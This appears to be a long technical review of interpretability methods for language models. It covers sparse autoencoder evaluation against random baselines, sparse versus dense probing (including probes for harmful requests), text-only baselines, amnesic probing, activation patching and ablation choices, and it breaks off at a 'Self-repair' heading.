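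The features in this test occurred independently, which is unrealistic. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. With 100 active latents, its reconstructions explained 95% of the variance, and the average cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest latent was 0.83. A Matryoshka SAE, also with 100 active latents, explained 84% of the variance, but its average similarity was 0.38. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

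For real activations there is no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built three null baselines:

- Frozen decoder: each latent's direction is random and stays fixed, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction starts out random and may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine when each latent is active, and only the decoder learns.

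They compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs on three tests. The interpretability test measured how accurately a language model could use a description of a latent to sort texts that activated it from texts that didn't. Sparse probing measured how well the single best latent could classify texts, for example by language or sentiment. The causal editing test used RAVEL, a benchmark that checks, for example, whether changing some latents can make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The best baseline for each test scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing.

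The full results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show more variation:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

So the headline figures for probing and editing come from different baselines. Not all of the gaps are noise. Across three layers in two language models, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between a fully trained SAE and a frozen variant, with three training runs of each. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at single-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20. But the gaps in probing are often small, and a researcher who saw only a frozen SAE's score of 0.69 would have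 no reason to suspect that its directions were random.

The size of the dictionary partly explains this. Sparse probing selects the latent that best separates two sets of texts, and with 73,728 to choose from, some will separate them reasonably well by chance. Even with a random encoder, the best latent kept more than half of the trained SAE's advantage over the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

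The interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. With either kind of frozen decoder, the encoder still learns as usual, so these baselines do not randomise what the two scores depend on. The frozen-encoder baseline does, and it did clearly worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. That is a considerable share for random weights, but the lower score suggests that learning the encoder matters.

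In the editing test, the decoder's directions matter, and the best baseline was the soft-frozen one. A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but in a space with 2,304 dimensions it allows a lot of movement. If r is a latent's random starting direction, the latent can move to

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is any unit vector at right angles to r. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. A feature's direction is therefore almost at right angles to r, and the latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with it by moving straight towards it. That is nearly thirty times the typical similarity by chance, and it is possible for every latent in the dictionary.

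Korznikov and colleagues argue that the constraint rules out learning real features. They calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 latents can point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This does not rule out a latent reaching a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, which may be enough for an edit to work.

They also tried tighter limits. The possible similarities in this table follow from the geometry, and the scores are theirs:

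| Minimum similarity to random start | Possible similarity to a feature | Causal editing | Probing, one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | about 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | about 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | about 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | about 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the scores fall between 0.80 and 0.95. But even at 0.95, a latent can be about fifteen times closer to a feature than it would be by chance. When the directions are completely fixed, the editing score drops to 0.56. This score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. Truly random directions therefore keep only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over that baseline.

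The same floor makes the editing results from the other two layers hard to use. Fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on those layers, and the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. The scores are close mostly because neither the trained SAEs nor the baselines could edit much.

Korznikov and colleagues based the limit of 0.8 on the training of an ordinary SAE. After 10% of its training, that SAE explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 with their starting points. They conclude that SAEs may get most of their performance from tiny adjustments to random directions. But because a direction can gain so much within that limit, the soft-frozen SAE looks more like an ordinary SAE stopped early in training than a random dictionary.

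### Weak autoencoders or weak metrics?

These results could mean that SAEs learn little, or that SAEs may learn a good deal that the usual metrics cannot detect. Korznikov and colleagues have moved towards the second reading. In one version of their abstract, they conclude that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, they conclude instead that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. They describe the findings in their November 2026 revision as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

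The softer wording fits the evidence better. When a partly random SAE scores as well as a trained one, this shows that the metric cannot distinguish them, but the trained SAE could have found a few real features or thousands. TopK, for example, was by far the best at recovering known features, but on real activations its frozen versions were still competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its advantage was an artefact of the synthetic data, but it could equally be real and undetected by the metrics.

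*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides independent evidence against the metrics too. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, by repeating its tests with new random seeds, checking them against synthetic SAEs with known answers, and tracking their results during training. Two metrics failed badly enough that he advises against using them. Even the most reliable one, a form of sparse probing, was poor at distinguishing variants of the same kind of SAE.

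The main evidence that SAEs learn little is the synthetic test, the only test here with known answers. Its result is a serious warning, because TopK recovered features almost perfectly only when they were equally frequent, and features of real text surely differ in frequency. But the recovery rate ranged from 7% to 43% depending on the type of SAE, so it is not a good estimate of what any particular SAE finds in a language model.

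### Dead salmon and statistical nulls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some points in its brain appeared to respond because a scan contains so many points that some will pass a significance test by chance, a problem known as multiple comparisons. According to *Go Figure* (2025), the study's only message was that researchers should correct for the number of tests, but people often cite it as proof that brain imaging is unreliable. The original data are lost, but *Go Figure* reports the same result from a scan of another dead salmon.

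Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem and some worse ones. They list reports that saliency maps, probes, SAEs and causal methods have produced plausible explanations of random networks. In their own demonstration, they fed 300 film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights and tested whether components of its activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Several did at the usual 5% threshold. Searching a dictionary carries the same risk. If 73,728 latents had nothing to do with sentiment, we would still expect about 3,700 of them to pass the same test.

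A standard correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. It would not deal with their other result, that a probe on the random network predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. A random network passes on some information about the words in a review, and words like "awful" reveal the review's sentiment. The probe's accuracy is real, but it is not evidence that the network computes sentiment. Méloux and colleagues class this error as a mismatch between the researcher's measurement and claim.

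Their remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised ones in a formal test. A researcher runs the same analysis on B randomised networks and counts the number b that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is then

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Méloux and colleagues found that, for probing, this test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the remaining effects.

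The choice of null determines what the test can show. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered, which Méloux and colleagues call a low bar. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block mattered, and comparison with a partly trained network can show whether the result appears only late in training. Rotating the activations at random should destroy a result that depends on individual neurons, but it makes no difference to a linear probe, whose weights can rotate to match. Several of these nulls need no retraining and take about as much compute as running the network once.

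Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. They also discuss the view that interpretability methods should be judged by their usefulness on concrete tasks rather than by statistical tests. They also prefer useful methods, but point out that a usefulness benchmark can still produce spurious findings if it has no null to compare against. Sparse probing is a usefulness benchmark, and an SAE with frozen random directions scored 0.69 on it.

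## Detecting concepts with and without sparse autoencoders

Many of the usual metrics cannot distinguish a good dictionary from a partly random one, so some researchers have compared SAEs with other tools on a practical task. Detecting a concept in text is a suitable task because the labels exist independently of the SAE, and the score does not depend on whether a latent has a convincing description. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, argue that if SAEs help people understand networks, they should improve results on a real task where the results are hard to fake.

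There was also reason to expect SAEs to do well, because a dense linear probe trained on only a few hundred examples can easily fit chance patterns in them. An activation in Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the model in the previous section, has 3,584 entries, and a dense linear probe has a weight for each. Such a probe can almost always separate 3,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

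*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the argument for training probes on sparse autoencoder latents. A probe may learn a true signal that holds everywhere, spurious correlations that hold only in the setting the training data came from, and noise that exists only in the training sample. If latents match real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should have less opportunity to learn noise or spurious correlations, so it should need less data and generalise better.

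### How sparse probing works

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses only k latents. Kantamneni and colleagues built theirs in five steps:

1. Run the language model on labelled texts and record the activation at the last token of each.
2. Pass each activation through the SAE's encoder to get its latents z.
3. For each latent j, compute s_j = |mean of z_j on positive texts − mean of z_j on negative texts|.
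4. Keep the k latents with the largest s_j and fit a logistic regression to them.
5. Score the resulting classifier on new texts by AUROC.

The SAE never uses the labels, which are needed only in the third and fourth steps. If a probe with k = 1 scores well, a single latent nearly matches the concept.

The selection rule doesn't account for differences in scale between latents. Suppose one latent averages 10 on baseball texts and 9 on others, while a second averages 0.5 on baseball texts and is inactive on others. The rule ranks the first higher, although the second may be a much better detector. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) mentions this problem and reports that correcting for scale helps when k is below 32 but is unnecessary for larger k.

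### 113 datasets and four hard conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from ones that were easy to state, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to subtle ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

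With so many SAEs and values of k to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on a given test set by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose methods without using the test data. They picked the baseline with the best score on separate validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates, picked again the same way, and compared the two test scores. This comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows" approach, measures how much SAE probes add to the existing baselines.

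With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. This was no great surprise. The latents are computed from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and an imperfect SAE loses some. Any advantage should appear when training a dense probe is difficult, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried four harder conditions:

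- Scarce data: as few as two training examples.
- Imbalance: anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples positive.
- Label noise: up to half of the training labels corrupted.
- Shifted data: test texts that differ systematically from the training texts, for instance because they are in another language.

When data were scarce or imbalanced, adding SAE probes did not improve average performance at any setting. The selection method does not work under label noise or data shift, because the validation data are mislabelled or unlike the test data, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. The SAE probe had no average advantage under label noise, and it often generalised worse than logistic regression on the eight tasks with shifted data.

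One of those tasks shows how a good latent can generalise badly. The probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and the shifted test set was in French. The best latent scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French. It could reasonably be described as detecting mentions of living rooms, but it did not detect them in every language.

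The researchers also considered whether the probes relied on irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank eight latents per task by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the score on the shifted test data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

### Gains that disappeared with better baselines

An earlier study at Anthropic found that SAE probes were slightly better than the baseline at detecting biology-related misuse. The SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so they could detect information that never reached the last token. The baseline likewise used the highest value of each entry in the activation, which summarises a prompt poorly because individual entries have no special meaning.

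Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the apparent gain on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token had beaten the baselines 2.2% of the time. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, with the baselines still limited to the last token. The researchers then gave the baselines a better way to use the whole prompt, an attention-pooled probe:

score = Σ_t w_t (v·x_t), where w_t = exp(q·x_t) / Σ_s exp(q·x_s)

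Here x_t is the activation at token t, and q and v are learned vectors. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the probe detects there. Adding this probe to the baselines lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%.

Other studies have found that SAE classifiers outperform baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss one by Gallifant and colleagues, which compared SAE classifiers on Gemma models with baselines that used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that how the baseline is built matters, but that pooling cannot explain the whole disagreement, since the studies also differed in models, data and classifiers.

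Kantamneni and colleagues' setup may have slightly favoured the baselines. They probed layer 20 of Gemma because the baselines did best there. A concept that needs only one latent at another layer might need many at layer 20, which would handicap a sparse probe more than a dense one. They also acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a mild advantage in probing. The results are therefore strong evidence that current SAEs rarely improve detection, but weaker evidence about how well SAEs describe the model.

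When positive examples are scarce, adding negative ones may also be a simpler remedy than using an SAE. Someone monitoring an AI system for rare misbehaviour may have only a few examples of it, but will usually have thousands of examples of normal behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained several kinds of probe on one to ten spam emails, with either an equal number of normal emails or 1,750 of them. The larger set raised AUROC by 0.045 on average for the five best probes. Extra negative examples raised it by 0.055 on a test of honesty, but the extra emails made little difference when the probes were tested on spam text messages.

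### Google DeepMind's study of harmful intent

Smith and colleagues studied one task in depth, detecting harmful user requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to comply) to some of the harmful requests. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

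The training set had 4,046 examples and the out-of-distribution set had 3,850. The out-of-distribution examples came from other sources and used jailbreaks and harmless disguises absent from training, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. A probe that had only learned the wording of the training jailbreaks should therefore have failed on them.

The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training set and above 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on new examples from the same distribution, but did distinctly worse out of distribution. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

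They suspected that the SAEs had seen too little conversation, so they trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap. They also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar data, but out of distribution it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the retrained one. With the original SAE, the probe on x̂ ranked roughly one in twenty out-of-distribution pairs of harmful and harmless prompts the wrong way round, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for the probe on x. Evidently, the SAE failed to reconstruct some of the information the probe needed.

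Lost information is only one possible cause. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to detect it. The SAE may also represent spurious correlations with as few latents as the true signal, in which case limiting the probe to a few latents would not favour the signal. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these causes contributed.

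SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could succeed without detecting harm. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. Dense probes also benefited from this correction, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

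Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of human and AI-written text. An SAE latent that fired mostly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. An ordinary probe revealed the same flaw when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was most active on punctuation. The SAE made the flaw easier to notice because descriptions of its latents already existed.

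After these results, the DeepMind team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues say that their own experiment alone would not have justified this. They also relied on other groups' negative results in probing, steering and the removal of dangerous knowledge, and reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it would not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines. They still expected to use SAEs to explore mysterious failures.

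### SAEBench and the value of better reconstruction

Researchers had mostly judged new SAE designs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether improvement on this measure carries over to anything else. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
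|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a description predicts when a latent is active |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents detect a labelled concept |
| Feature absorption | How often the main latents for a concept miss cases that more specific latents cover |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone |
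| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents stops a biased classifier from using, say, gender to predict profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's probe |

Feature absorption helps explain why a latent with a good description can be a poor detector. Every pig is a mammal, so a "mammal" latent is redundant when a "pig" latent is active. The SAE can activate one fewer latent on pigs by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig". The second latent will look like a mammal detector unless it is tested on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

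Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better task scores. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but scored best on five of the eight metrics at typical levels of sparsity. The original ReLU design was worst at preserving the model's predictions, yet some ReLU SAEs with unusually many active latents had the best scores on single-latent probing. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability but worsened absorption in most designs.

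Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight sparse autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than it looks, because two of the five metrics were the ones Chanin advises against. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing did better on this kind of check, but its scores reach their ceiling early. With probes that could use 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features that its dictionary was large enough to include, even though the average similarity between its latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

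SAEBench's original sparse probing test uses 35 tasks from five datasets. Chanin estimates that two SAEs must differ in accuracy by about 0.035 on the test's single-latent version before one run of each is enough to tell them apart. A newer version of the test, with Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, requires a difference of only 0.004.

In SAEBench, a probe on single entries of the residual stream scored 0.65, and every SAE clearly beat it. This baseline is easy to beat, since even Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with frozen random directions scored higher on the same kind of test.

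### Searching for concepts nobody has named

In all of these detection tasks, the researcher knows the concept in advance and can collect labels for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are least useful for such tasks. The negative results they cite all involve concepts known in advance, including the detection scores in AxBench, a benchmark mainly for steering. In their positive examples, researchers start with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and look for a concept that answers it.

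Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to generate hypotheses from text. They train the SAE on embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts), select latents that predict an outcome such as clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, common phrases or simply prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

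A latent can help researchers find a hypothesis even if it is an unreliable detector. Once it has led them to "protest", they can label the headlines for protest directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A latent that misses a third of the protest headlines may still give them the right idea, but using it as a monitor would leave a third of the cases undetected.

This is a good reason not to assume that SAEs fail at everything because they fail at detection. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against SAEs as detectors. Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after the results were known, and some of their main examples come from their own group. Searching thousands of latents also raises the multiple-comparisons problem, so the hypotheses need testing on new data. Even if a hypothesis about headlines holds up, that isn't evidence that a language model uses the concept.

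Discoveries made with SAEs also need to be compared with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, which led them to suspect errors in CoLA, a widely used grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels checked. Logistic regression found many of the same errors without an SAE. However, they point out that a dense probe like this one can reveal only the single most relevant pattern, while an SAE can list several separately.

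### Classifiers that see only the text

Both kinds of probe compared so far use the network's activations, but either may detect little more than keywords. Comparing them with a classifier that uses only the text can check for this.

The usual choice is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts, each multiplied by a factor such as log(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. The factor is close to zero for common words like "the" and large for rare ones like "shortstop". A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. This is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, but its inputs are the scaled word counts instead of activations.

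This baseline can change how we interpret a result. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe on layer 11 of a language model was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described. TF-IDF scored 54.6%, and a probe on the model's initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, scored 54.5%, so the layers contributed about nine points. A control with shuffled labels scored 10.6%, so using it as the only comparison would have attributed 53 points to the network.

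How much a probe improves on a word-based classifier depends on the concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF reaches an AUROC of 0.904 on toxicity, which a few words are often enough to identify. On sentiment, TF-IDF scores 0.83 and a probe scores 0.97, because phrases like "not bad" mean something different from their separate words. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-based classifier did significantly worse than an attention probe.

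Whether probes detect harmful requests better than text-only classifiers depends heavily on the test set. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which simple word counts detected malicious inputs as well as probes did. Tsatsos therefore used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" On prompt types absent from training, probes on four models beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC.

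On a second set of prompts, from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sound harmful in one benchmark. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Smith and colleagues' near-perfect probe did far better on similar prompts, but comparing it with SAE probes does not show how well a text-only classifier could have done on the same data.

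The baseline matters even more when a probe is meant to detect what a model has learned. Questions about obscure or recent events are harder, so a probe that predicts when the model will answer wrongly may only be detecting hard questions. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, scored each probe by its margin over the best of four classifiers that did not use activations. These classifiers used the question's words or features such as its length, subject and expected difficulty.

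On Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, activations improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. They were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, adding 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. Activations helped more with predicting correctness on Llama 3.2 3B, where they added 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions.

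Kazei also warns that small positive margins can arise by chance. The probe's score is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best of four classifiers, so the probe would tend to score slightly higher even if the activations added nothing.

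## Changing one component and measuring the effect

A probe that beats every text-only classifier shows that a network has computed something about its input, but later layers may not use the result. To test whether they do, researchers change the activation and measure the effect on the output.

### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed six grammatical and other properties of words from BERT's last layer, one at a time, and checked whether the model could still predict words. Their procedure had three steps:

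1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove each direction w that the probe uses, by replacing every activation x with x − (w·x)w, where w has length one.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing the most common label.

Any large change can damage a network, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict and was right 94% of the time before any removal. The other results, in percent, were:

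| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

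Probe accuracy for a property did not predict how much damage removing that property caused, and the rank correlation was close to zero. Grammatical relations were the hardest property for probes to read, but removing them caused the most damage. A probe could find the start of a phrase fairly well (guessing would score 59%), yet removing that information caused no damage.

Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and the number of directions removed varied widely. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence, because removing them took few directions and did not hurt the model's performance. Even so, Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one.

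Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions now did more damage than removing the chosen ones, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT used either property. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label: the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. Removing the 45 part-of-speech directions cut word accuracy from 94% to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%. BERT's last layer seems to use parts of speech, but much of the 82-point drop under the original method came from destroying other information.

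### Activation patching

Amnesic probing removes a property from a whole layer. Activation patching can narrow the search to a single component, such as one attention head. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect and three runs of the model, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as follows:

1. Clean run: give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
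2. Corrupted run: give it "The Colosseum is in".
3. Patched run: give it "The Colosseum is in" again, but replace one component's output with the value saved from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The normalised effect is then

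(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. An effect of 0.75 doesn't mean the component is responsible for three quarters of the answer, because the effects of different components can add up to more than 1. For example, if one component passes its result to another, patching either may restore most of the answer.

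The result also depends on how the prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not components that encode that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

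Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its key words instead of swapping the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect peaked sharply at MLP layers around layer 16, as an influential earlier study had found. With swapped words, the peak was only a half to a fifth as high and hardly stood out.

Zhang and Nanda also compared noise and word swaps on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The two methods picked out different sets of attention heads. Earlier research using more detailed methods had found "name movers", heads that copy the right name to the output, and both noise and word swaps missed some of them. Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps because noise may produce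 activations unlike any the model normally processes.

Some researchers prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer because it can also reveal components that work against that answer. If the probability of "Paris" is already near zero in the corrupted run, such a component can hardly lower it further, but it can still lower the logit difference.

### Restoring and disrupting

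Patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two can give opposite answers, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two components, A and B, that feed into a third:

| | Disrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
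| AND: the output needs both A and B | The answer is lost | No effect |
| OR: the output needs either A or B | No effect | The answer returns |

If two components are redundant, disrupting either one changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher who disrupts one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although disrupting both would stop the model from producing the answer.

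A successful restoration can also make a late component look as if it works alone. In another example from the same paper, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring only the neuron brings back "Prize", because its clean value already includes the information the head copied. Disrupting the head would show that it was needed. These tests each cover one component, so a claim about a whole circuit needs separate tests.

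### What to put in place of a removed component

When no suitable second prompt exists, researchers can ablate a component, which means replacing its output with something uninformative. Several replacements are possible, but none is neutral.

Suppose a component outputs +1 when the subject of a sentence is singular and −1 when it is plural, and the two cases are equally common. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, which the component never produces, so in this case it has the same effect as zero ablation. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another sentence chosen at random. That value is always one the component can produce, but half the time it is wrong for the original sentence, so later layers may receive a plural signal along with other evidence that the subject is singular.

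Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing is the insertion of false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions on the task. Values drawn at random without regard to the input do at least as much damage on average, because no single value does less damage than the best constant.

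They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, using the IOI task. The last column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method, for the median component:

| Ablation | Replacement | Plausibility of the new value | Optimal damage as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Often far from anything the component outputs | 11% |
| Mean | Average over a dataset | Near the middle of its range, but may never occur | 33% |
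| Resample | Its output on another input | Real, but may contradict the rest of the input | 18% |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | Fits the rest of the network best, but may never occur | 100% |

For a typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value, not from losing the component's information.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that, with zero ablation, the reduced models had to keep more components to still perform well.

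Optimal ablation, like mean ablation, can miss a component that the network depends on. If a component adds the same vector on every input, replacing its output with the mean changes nothing, so the component scores zero even if the network would fail without that vector. Zero ablation would reveal the dependence.

"Removing" a component may not even remove its signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare a component's value on a true statement with its value on a false version of the same statement. If a(x) is its value on the current statement and m is the midpoint between the two values, then replacing a(x) with v gives a dose of

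λ = (v − m) / (a(x) − m)

A dose of λ = 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. For example, if a neuron has a value of 4 on the true statement and 0 on the false one, then m = 2. Zero ablation on the true statement gives λ = (0 − 2)/(4 − 2) = −1, so later layers receive the signal for a false statement. On the false statement, the neuron is already at 0, so λ = 1 and ablation changes nothing.

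### Self-repair

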